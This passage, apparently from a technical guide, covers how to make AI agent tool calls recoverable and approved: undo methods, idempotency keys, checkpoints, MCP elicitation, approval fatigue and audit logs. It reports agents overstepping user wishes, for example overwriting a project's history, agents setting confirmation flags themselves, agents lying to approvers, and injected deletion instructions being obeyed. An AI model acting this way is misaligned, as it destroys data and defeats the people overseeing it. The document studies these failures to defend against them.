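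The airline gains may not come from the search either. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed every relation that could justify an airline change, so POLAR refused nearly all of them. The score rose by 0.087, versus 0.080 with the full version. A weak model makes many wrong changes, so refusing nearly all of them can raise its score. POLAR never runs or simulates the undo sequence it finds, so a wrong entry can make an irreversible call look safe.

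The two approaches could work together, although nobody has tested the combination. A fixed class could set how a tool is usually treated, and a search could make that treatment stricter when current data rules out the expected undo. Asking a person about a call with no undo is more practical than refusing it, as the blocked returns show.

### Reversible mistakes can still do serious harm

Suppose an agent charges $2,000 to the wrong customer's card. The charge is R2 because the shop can refund it, but the refund takes five days and the customer's rent payment fails in the meantime. By contrast, a thank-you email with a spelling mistake is R4 but harms nobody.

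Anthropic's sample contains examples of this mismatch. Claude rated the risk of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although reading a record changes nothing, while sending automatic meeting reminders, which can't be unsent, averaged 1.7.

Waghmare and Sufi do not intend their classes to replace a severity rating, and a registry should record severity separately. A useful entry describes the worst that one wrong call could do before anyone reverses it. The shop could then let its agent send order confirmations without asking, despite their R4 rating, if the messages use a fixed template and go only to the address on the account. It could require approval for large charges even though it can refund them.

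A severity rating can't replace a reversibility rating, since the rule that required approval only for high-severity calls held just 9 of the 29 attack actions. The two ratings also call for different limits. A pre-approved budget for R2 charges should cap each charge as well as the daily total, because one wrong charge of $2,000 can hurt a customer far more than wrong charges of $50 to forty different people.

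## Making an action recoverable

A tool's class, from R0 to R4, records whether the shop can undo a call, but someone still has to build the undo. The shop can use four main methods, each of which needs some support from the tool or the system behind it.

| Method | Example in the shop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the earlier state | Copy a staff note before editing it | A way to read the complete old state and write it back |
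| Compensation | Cancel a pickup after booking it | A second tool that offsets the first, and the details it needs |
| Staging | Keep an email in an outbox until the task is finished | A draft or pending state, or a task that can wait |
| Dry run or expiring hold | Get a price for a pickup, or reserve a driver for ten minutes | A preview with no effects, or a reservation that lapses by itself |

### Saving the earlier state

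Before each `edit_note` call, the enforcement point saves a copy of the complete note and adds the copy's reference number to the log. Waghmare and Sufi want the record to specify how the shop restores copies and how long it keeps them. Restoring a note won't undo effects outside it, such as a message the warehouse system sent in response to the edit.

Restoring a file can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four variants of a test file with different characters and line endings. The first method puts the whole saved file back. The second does so only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to work out which changes were the agent's. Each method gave the same result on all four variants.

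| After the agent's edit | Whole file put back | Restored only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the file | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

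Restoring a whole file from a saved copy can erase changes other people have made since, even though the file then matches the copy exactly. In one database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row.

A conditional undo avoids this. In another database test, Waghmare and Sufi changed a value back only if it was still the one the agent had written. The undo worked when a colleague had meanwhile changed a different row. When the colleague had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value in place. The shop can restore notes this way and pass any conflict to an employee.

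An undo command can also fail to restore part of the state. During a merge, Git, the version-control system, keeps temporary files that record which lines of work it is joining. When an agent committed a pending merge and then ran the documented undo, the branch and the project files returned to their earlier state, but the merge records didn't, so Git would treat the next commit as an ordinary one instead of a merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

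Whether a closed browser tab is recoverable depends on the page and the browser. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts in a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a rich-text editor came back empty in all three. When the page saved every change in the browser's local storage, the full draft always came back. The browsers ran under different settings, which may explain some of the difference between them.

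Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often an undo fails in practice. The colleague's change also always came before the undo began, so the cases didn't test a change made during it. A program that checks a file and then overwrites it can erase a change made between those two steps, a risk that a database can avoid by checking and replacing a value in one step.

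### Compensating for an action

Compensation is the usual method when a tool has already changed something in another company's system. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the "sagas" that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. Databases can normally group changes into one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. This works badly for long jobs, because they can slow other work down and one failure can force many other jobs to roll back. A saga splits a long job into short transactions and gives each a compensating operation. If a later transaction fails, the system runs the compensating operations for those already completed.

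Suppose a customer exchanges the kettle for a more expensive one. The agent reserves the new kettle, books a pickup for the old one and tries to charge the $15 difference, but the card is declined. It then cancels the pickup and releases the reservation. It undoes the steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

To cancel the pickup, the agent needs the booking number that `book_pickup` returned. If the record's output entry removes that number, the agent can't cancel. The record should also give the cancellation deadline, the fee and what counts as success, since a cancellation can fail if the driver is already on the way. Cancelling also can't withdraw any text the customer has already received about the pickup.

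### Staging an action

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes "write staging", in which an agent writes to a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it final. If the draft is wrong, someone can discard it without changing the official record. If the system that holds the record doesn't support both steps, a company can build its own staging layer in front of it, with a person to start the final step, but this takes longer.

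For email, the staging layer can be an outbox. When the agent calls `send_email`, the enforcement point stores the message and sends it once the rest of the task has succeeded. Until then, it must report the email to the agent as queued, not sent, or the agent may tell the customer that the email has gone out.

Staging doesn't work when the agent needs the result in order to continue. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, an agent that negotiates for someone can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

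### Dry runs and expiring holds

Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. The agent then finds that it is over budget and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

A dry run would have shown the total of 1,600 euros before the agent spent anything. This only works if the tool offers a preview that has no effects and uses the same rules as the real call. The preview can still go out of date, because the price may rise before the agent books.

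A hold solves that problem by reserving the flight and its price for a fixed time. The agent confirms both bookings once it has checked the total, and if it crashes first, the holds lapse on their own. The tool has to specify when a hold expires, how to release it and who can see it in the meantime. Many tools don't offer holds because the seller can't sell the seat to anyone else while it is held.

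### A refund whose reply is lost

Suppose the enforcement point asks the payment company to refund $30 for the broken kettle, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The company may have paid the refund, or the request may never have reached it. The shop can't tell which, so retrying could refund the customer twice, and doing nothing could leave them without a refund.

| What the shop does | If the company paid | If the company didn't pay |
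|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | The customer receives $60 | The customer receives $30 |
| Assumes the refund worked | The customer receives $30 | The customer receives nothing |
| Charges $30 to reverse the refund, and sends a new kettle instead | The customer has a new kettle and no refund, as intended | The customer has a new kettle but has paid an extra $30 |

An idempotency key makes it safe to try again. It is a unique label for one intended action, and it works as follows:

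1. Before the first attempt, the enforcement point creates a key for this refund, saves it with the order and amount, and sends it with the request.
2. The payment company stores the key with the result of the request.
3. If no reply arrives, the enforcement point sends the same request with the same key.
4. If the company has already paid, it returns the original result without paying again. Otherwise, it pays now.

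The customer receives $30 once in either case. But if the shop would rather send a new kettle, retrying could trigger the refund. The shop instead needs a status query, which asks the company what happened to the request with that key. If the company paid, the shop can reverse the refund, and if the company refused the request, there is nothing to reverse. If the answer is "not found", the request may still be on its way, so the shop has to wait for a final answer or ask the company to block the key.

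The key has to identify the refund, not the attempt, because a new key for each retry would allow a second payment. The order number alone is too broad, because if the same order later needed a legitimate refund for a broken toaster, the company would treat it as a repeat of the first. Combining the order and complaint numbers would work. The company has to remember the key for as long as the shop might retry. The enforcement point should count the $30 against the agent's daily budget until it knows the outcome.

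An MCP server can label a tool safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov note that this label does not provide an idempotency key. A tool that accepts a key can declare it only in its input schema. The registry record should therefore specify which argument carries the key, how long the key stays valid and how to query a call's status. MCP's November 2025 revision added experimental "tasks", which let a caller use an identifier to check on a long-running call. This does not help if the reply containing the identifier is lost.

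### Eight anomalies

The three refund mistakes are the first three of the eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov list. Each is a way for a task to leave the world in the wrong state, or risk doing so, even if every tool works correctly.

| Anomaly | Example | What helps prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The shop repeats a refund and pays twice | An idempotency key |
| Missing effect | The shop closes the complaint, but the refund never happened | A status query, or tools that can prepare an action before committing to it |
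| Orphaned compensation | The shop reverses a refund without knowing whether it happened | A check of the outcome before compensating |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trip, but a non-refundable ticket remains | Staging, or a compensation that works |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the manager refuses to approve it | A dry run or an expiring hold |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | Tracking which actions depend on which, and delaying the final step |
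| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same document | Software that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom consequence | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see the offer before it is final |

An orphaned compensation is a fault even if the refund turns out to have happened, because the software acted without confirming the original payment. It is not a fault if the compensating tool itself checks for that payment before reversing it. A premature effect is a fault only if the operator's rules forbid it. For example, if cancelling a pickup is free, the shop may reasonably book one before a manager approves the exchange.

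Trofimov and Novikov explain how they arrived at the eight but haven't proved the list complete. When a call's outcome is unknown, for example, they reason that software can only repeat the call, carry on as if it had worked, or reverse it, since waiting postpones the choice. The list leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, and tools that don't behave as described in their records. For each of the eight, MCP's annotations can't fully express the support needed to prevent it.

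### Four limits on what software can guarantee

Some of these anomalies remain possible however well the shop builds its own software, because it can't see or control what happens inside the tool. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits, which they argue from their definitions without formal proofs:

- If a tool offers no way to establish what happened, the shop can't both finish the task after a lost reply and guarantee a correct result. It needs an idempotency key, a status query or a lasting acknowledgement.
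- If two agents make irreversible changes to the same thing and the order matters, no general method can repair the conflict afterwards. Something has to put the changes in order first.
- Once an outsider has seen an effect and acted on it, compensation can't undo the outsider's action.
- If a task needs irreversible actions from several tools, the shop can't guarantee that all of them happen or none do. It might pay a supplier and then crash before paying the courier. Avoiding this requires tools that can all prepare their actions first and then commit to them together.

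The first limit should influence which payment company the shop chooses. If only one company accepts idempotency keys, they are worth a slightly higher fee. If a tool has neither keys nor a status query, an employee may have to check the company's account statement each time a reply is lost.

### Three systems that automate recovery

Perera and colleagues' software, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), automates sagas for agents. It logs every tool call, and when one fails, it retries the call if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't help, it uses a language model to find another tool. As a last resort, it compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and adds a summary to the agent's context. Developers can declare which tool compensates for which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP definition. Otherwise, RAC relies on a language model's guess.

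RAC and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance, both succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. Perera and colleagues then wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each task three times.

| Agent | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions in its prompt | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
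| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC was clearly ahead with the weaker model, but instructions in the prompt worked just as well with the stronger one. Nine runs are too few to be conclusive. In the task that tests compensation most directly, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails and the agent must then cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini and in none with GPT-5.4.

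If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it also assumes that the tool has no side effects. In the shop, it would treat `send_email` as harmless. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because stopping at every tool without a compensation would block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. A registry removes the need for this assumption because it distinguishes tools that have no side effects from tools whose effects can't be undone.

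Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages the whole task instead. The agent's file changes go into a separate copy of its workspace, and its outgoing messages go into an outbox. Cordon also tracks which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end, it checks everything together and either makes the changes final and releases the messages, or discards them all. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the check can trace the message back to the key.

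Before committing, Cordon writes a list of the pending changes and messages. If it crashes, it uses this list to finish the commit or roll it back. Each message has an idempotency key, and Cordon doesn't resend one that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so Cordon would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones. With every approval granted, Cordon increased the average task time from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds.

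The rollback results are easier to apply elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had an agent make a mess of a workspace in five ways, three times each. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Two common Git commands left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent couldn't continue correctly in any trial. When a third command deleted untracked files, the agent could continue correctly in 12 of 15. The other three trials failed because Git didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it, so they don't cover a plugin that contacts a service directly.

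*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with staging and adds protection for agents that work on the same resources. It sorts tool calls into three main groups. Reversible calls run immediately, and Atomix compensates for them if the task fails. It delays calls that can wait, such as writes to local files, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the task commits.

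Before it commits a task, Atomix closes the task's list of actions so that no more can be added. It then waits until no earlier task can still affect the same resources. If another task has changed something the agent read, Atomix cancels the work and has the agent try again with current data. For example, if one agent cancels an order while another is changing its delivery address, the second can't commit a change based on the old order.

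Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, giving each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the steps achieved 53%, a difference that is not statistically significant with 30 tasks. Six other methods achieved 0% to 7%.

Atomix did much better than checkpoint restoration at holding back emails. The test included 500 runs in which the task failed or changed course and the email should not have gone out.

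| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Atomix with email in the wrong group | 300 |
| Checkpoint restoration | 200 |
| Reserving each action, then confirming or cancelling it | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix wasn't the only method to hold back every email, so a shop with one agent could probably get the same protection from a simple outbox. Atomix is more useful when agents share resources. When four agents made conflicting changes to the same orders, locking an order only during each call allowed an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, and Atomix allowed none.

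Someone has to describe every tool to Atomix correctly, which took about 17 lines of code per tool. In 200 test runs, listing too few of the resources a tool touches led to 66 conflicts, while listing too many only slowed the agents down, so it is safer for reviewers to list a resource when in doubt. The prototype runs as a single process on one computer, so a company with agents on many machines would need to extend it. If a task has two irreversible actions and the second fails, Atomix can only report that the first has already happened.

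### Restoring an agent does not restore the world

Many agent frameworks save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, so that a long task can resume after a crash. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 such systems by what they mainly restore.

| What the checkpoint mainly covers | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent's conversation and progress | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| The files in a project | Hermes, Cline |
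| A whole virtual computer, including running programs | E2B |

Even a complete copy of the computer doesn't include the customer's bank account or inbox. Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint, pays a refund and then crashes. The restored agent has no memory of the payment and may make it again. In LangGraph, for example, resuming from a checkpoint repeats every later step, including tool calls. If the agent instead records the refund as paid before sending it, a crash between the two steps would leave the customer unpaid.

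Restoring only part of an agent's state can also mislead it. Cline lets a user restore the files but keep the conversation. If the restored files are from before a security fix, the agent may still remember that the code passed a security scan, although the restored files would fail that scan.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if the restored agent sends the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Code running a small open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated transaction numbers. The model wrote the transaction numbers itself, and in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint it wrote a new one and the bank paid twice. None of the 10 trials without a restore produced a duplicate payment. A better model might not fix this, because language models can produce different text from the same input even at their most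 predictable settings.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the two calls had the same purpose, the agent would get the original result and the tool wouldn't run again. If they differed, for example in the recipient, the software would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this, and the model making the comparison could be wrong. For refunds, the shop can avoid that risk by having the enforcement point create the key from the order and complaint numbers and store it outside the checkpoint.

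The shop should also check the state of the world before a restored agent acts. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, does this in its test environments by comparing recorded tool outputs, database values and fingerprints of the state after each restore. The shop's host can look up every call the agent made after the checkpoint, query the status of any that lack a result and add the answers to the model's context. The $30 refund would then appear in the context before the model could propose another.

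## Asking a person before a consequential call

The shop's refund record requires an employee to approve any refund above $50, and a tool's reversibility class can mark other calls that need approval. Someone still has to build the step that stops the call and asks a person to approve it.

### Two places to ask

When an agent calls `delete_account`, software can stop the call at two points. The host can show its own prompt before it forwards the call. Alternatively, the server can receive the call and then put a question to the user through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes the exchange, which for a deletion would go as follows:

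1. The host sends `tools/call` and declares that it can relay questions.
2. Instead of a result, the server returns a message and a short form.
3. The host shows both, along with the server's name, and the user accepts, declines or closes the window.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's response, and the server deletes the account only if the user accepted.

If the server needs a password or payment details, it has to send the user to a web page instead, so that the host never sees what the user types.

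A host can prompt a person before a call to any tool from any server. A server often has more information about the case, such as an unpaid refund on the account, and can include it in its own prompt.

In the shop, both questions could reach the wrong person, because the service agent is talking to the customer, who would approve their own refund. The enforcement point therefore has to send the request to an employee. It also can't assume that a person gave the answer. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python kit warns that a client that is itself an agent may generate the response automatically.

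### When each side relies on the other

A server can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user. The specification doesn't define what a server should do when the host can't relay its question to the user, so some servers refuse the call (fail closed) and others go ahead (fail open).

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server that asks the user before deleting a whole database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. By default, the popular hosts Cline and LibreChat neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls, so with either one the server deletes the database without anyone being asked. Another server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Some clients do, but the server can't check whether the one it is connected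 to does.

Other servers require an argument such as `confirm=true`. If the model leaves it out, the server returns an error explaining how to set it, and the model tries again. This requirement might make a model reconsider, but the model sets the argument itself, so it doesn't show that a person agreed. In runs where the user had requested a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the argument on its first call 135 times out of 160, without consulting the user. A confirmation code has the same flaw if the server gives it to the model to send back.

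The shop can still use such a flag by removing `confirm` from the schema the model sees and having the enforcement point add it after an employee approves the call.

### How often nobody asks

Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts. For the servers, they sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible repositories in the official MCP Registry, taking the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and 800 others at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

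A program picked out tools that looked destructive, and two AI models classified 366 of them. A third model settled disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools to be destructive. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. Because the program missed most destructive tools, Yao and colleagues also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and adjusted their estimates.

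| Confirmation by the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Only a label saying the tool is destructive | 20% |
| A step that the model can complete by itself | 8.9% |
| Asks a person, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) fall in the first two rows and have no confirmation by the server. The label in the second row rarely helps, because it did not change the default behaviour of 39 of the 41 hosts in the study.

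Even servers that use elicitation seldom require an answer. In the sample, 168 tools prompted the user by default before a destructive action. If the host couldn't relay the prompt, 100 of them accepted a flag or code that the model could supply, 30 ran without confirmation and only 38 refused.

The 41 hosts, all popular open-source projects, were 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. By default, 32 hosts had no approval step (16 applications and all 16 SDKs). Of the other nine applications, seven prompted before ordinary calls, one decided from the server's annotations, and one left the decision to an AI classifier. Most of the SDKs let developers add an approval step, but developers have to know that it is missing.

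Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the call would run without enforced approval. The host's prompt covered 31.9%, and the server's questions covered 2.9%. With the SDKs included, the share without enforced approval was 74.9%.

Because servers contribute so little, the result depends mostly on which applications are in the list. Adding seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, reduced the 60.7% to 47.5%. The study also counts pairs rather than calls, so it doesn't measure what share of real deletions happen without approval. A company can check whether its own host shows an approval prompt by connecting it to a harmless test tool.

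A missing approval prompt matters because some models follow injected instructions. In a test using four of the SDKs, four of five low-cost models carried out an injected deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did.

### Three ways to close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host or every server changed its default. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers harmless tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive.

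| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that end in refusal | Harmless pairs where the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation requests everywhere would achieve little, because few servers send them. Prompting for every tool without a safe label would close most of the gap. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose servers label them read-only or non-destructive. The real figure is probably higher, since including the tools the program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The main drawback is that the number of prompts for harmless tools would more than double.

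If every destructive tool failed closed, none would run without approval, but most would not run at all. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse even after the host had asked and the user had agreed, because it couldn't see the approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked.

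Someone building a registry now would do better to start on the host's side. The enforcement point can use the reviewed record, instead of the server's label, to decide when to ask a person. A destructive tool would then trigger a request even if its label were false, and a harmless tool wouldn't trigger one just because it had no label. Reviewing each tool takes time, but the organization needs that review anyway before it switches a tool on.

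### Approval fatigue

A prompt is little use if people approve it without reading it. Parkinson and colleagues mention a report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that hands most approvals to an AI classifier. When Anthropic introduced the feature as an optional preview in March, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

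These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, because if 30 of 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97%. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

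Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so employees protecting their company's systems might do better. Even so, the decline during a session is a reason for caution about prompting for everything.

People who tire of prompts also turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

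A classifier doesn't get tired, but it makes other mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In these misses, it had usually detected the danger but treated a related request as consent, such as taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the shop, a classifier could reasonably hold suspicious calls below the $50 threshold, but it shouldn't replace the employee who reviews calls above it.

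The shop can also ask fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some probably just preferred another approach, but they must have read the plan to know that. For an exchange, an employee could approve the new kettle, the pickup and the $15 charge together instead of answering three prompts.

The shop can occasionally send its staff a fake request that they ought to refuse, to find out whether they are reading the requests. The enforcement point must never run the fake, even if they approve it. If staff often approve the fakes, they are probably getting too many requests.

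### Approving exactly what runs

Even an attentive employee can approve the wrong call if the agent writes the description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker who controls the agent adds a blind copy to another address and has the agent leave the copy out of its description. The researchers asked 15 language models to act as the approver. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the call's actual arguments.

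Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

- Trusted software writes the description from the action itself.
- The description includes everything that matters for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy.
- The agent can't alter the display or answer the prompt.
- The approval works only for the action the person saw.

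Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that follows similar rules. In the shop, a refund of $80 would go through it like this:

1. The enforcement point converts the call to its standard form, stores it and computes a hash of it.
2. It builds a card from the stored call, showing the order, the customer and the amount.
3. An employee approves the card on a phone, which signs a message containing the hash and a number that is valid only once.
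4. The enforcement point runs the stored call once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, their hash won't match and the enforcement point refuses them.

Much agent software leaves out part of this. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test whether approval was tied to the action in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them the call could change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the agent resumed. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier state let the same approval work twice.

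Elicitation doesn't provide this link either, because the host shows whatever message the server writes. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions.

In simulations where the agent lied about its action, the approver let through 54% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. But an approver who believed the agent's explanation did no better with the card until the researchers removed the explanation, so the shop should probably leave the explanation out. Across a wider set of attacks, the 15 language models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the results don't show how many attacks an employee would catch.

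Asking for approval on a phone instead of a trusted screen on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference, because none of the attacks took over that screen. The phone's advantage is its signature, which lets an outsider check who approved what. A small shop could start by having staff approve calls on a page that the agent can't reach.

An attacker can also keep sending approval requests until somebody approves one by mistake. None of the seven mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested against this attack limited the requests. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated approver.

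A card is easy to write for `issue_refund`, which takes only an order and an amount, but much harder to write for a shell command. Weng's prototype did not prompt for 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. Trusting more programs would reduce the second figure but let more misuse through. This is another reason to give an agent narrow tools instead of a shell.

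The effect of a call can also change between approval and execution, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls "stale consent". Suppose an employee approves an email to the returns team's mailing list, and someone adds an outside address to the list before the email goes out. The enforcement point can avoid this by looking up the actual addresses before asking for approval and checking them again just before sending. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 the approval didn't cover what the software did, and in 5 the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Holding one call for approval also doesn't stop work the agent has already started, so there must be a separate way to pause that work.

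A person who approves calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose a customer has told the shop not to share their address with other companies. The agent copies the address into a staff note and later asks to email the note to a supplier. An employee who sees only "send note 52" has no reason to object. The paper's remedy is to track where data came from and tell the approver what the pending action would complete, here disclosing the customer's address.

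### Prompts and sandboxes

Model Context Protocol's March post describes two camps among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed annotations than MCP now offers.

Research on fatigue supports the developers. A sandbox without network access blocks the two-hundredth upload as reliably as the first, and it works when everyone is asleep. But Anthropic considers sandboxes high-maintenance. Its reasons are that someone has to configure each new capability and that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one, since both need a connection to the payment company.

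Large companies want to write rules that require approval for destructive tools, or that block tools that reach the outside world once an agent has read private data. These rules depend on knowing what each tool does. A reviewed registry record can provide that information, unlike a sandbox.

The better choice depends on where the agent's actions take effect. A coding agent that works on a copy of the shop's website can run in a sandbox without prompts, and an employee can review all its changes once before they go live. The service agent's refunds and emails take effect outside any sandbox, so the shop can rely on scopes for the routine ones and ask an employee before large refunds and account deletions.

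If the service agent works overnight, the enforcement point should hold such a call until morning and treat no reply as a refusal. The agent can tell the customer that a colleague will decide the next day. Before running a call that has waited for hours, the enforcement point should check that the shop still owes the refund, because a colleague may have since paid it by hand.

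## Keeping a record of every call

The shop needs a log of every call the agent proposed, including those the enforcement point refused. An employee who arrives to find a refund waiting for approval can use it to check what else the agent did overnight. Months later, the shop may need it when a customer disputes a payment or an auditor asks who allowed one.

### What an entry has to answer

According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed that rule. For example, if the shop's entries omit the amount, an auditor can't check that an employee approved every refund above $50.

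The entry below records an $80 refund. It draws on the eight fields in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) and adds the registry record's version and the way to undo the call.

| Question | Entry | Written |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | `orders/issue_refund`, order ORD-20417733, 8000 cents | Before the call |
| Which agent, and for whom? | Service agent 2, for customer C-5521 | Before |
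| Under which permission? | Capability P-118, registry record version 3 | Before |
| What had the agent read? | The customer's message and the order, with a hash of each | Before |
| What did the policy decide, and why? | Held under rule REF-4 (above $50), then allowed after employee E-17 approved this exact call at 09:12 | Before |
| How could the shop undo it? | Class R3: the shop can only ask the customer to pay again | Before |
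| What did the enforcement point send? | The same order and amount, with idempotency key ORD-20417733/K-88 | Before |
| What changed? | The payment company accepted refund RF-70211 for 8000 cents | After the call |
| Did the final checks pass? | Yes, the order and amount match | After |

The registry version matters because the limits change. Without it, an auditor might judge a December refund by rules the shop adopted in March. The hashes of what the agent had read help an investigator find the message or web page behind a bad call. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and may contain private information, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

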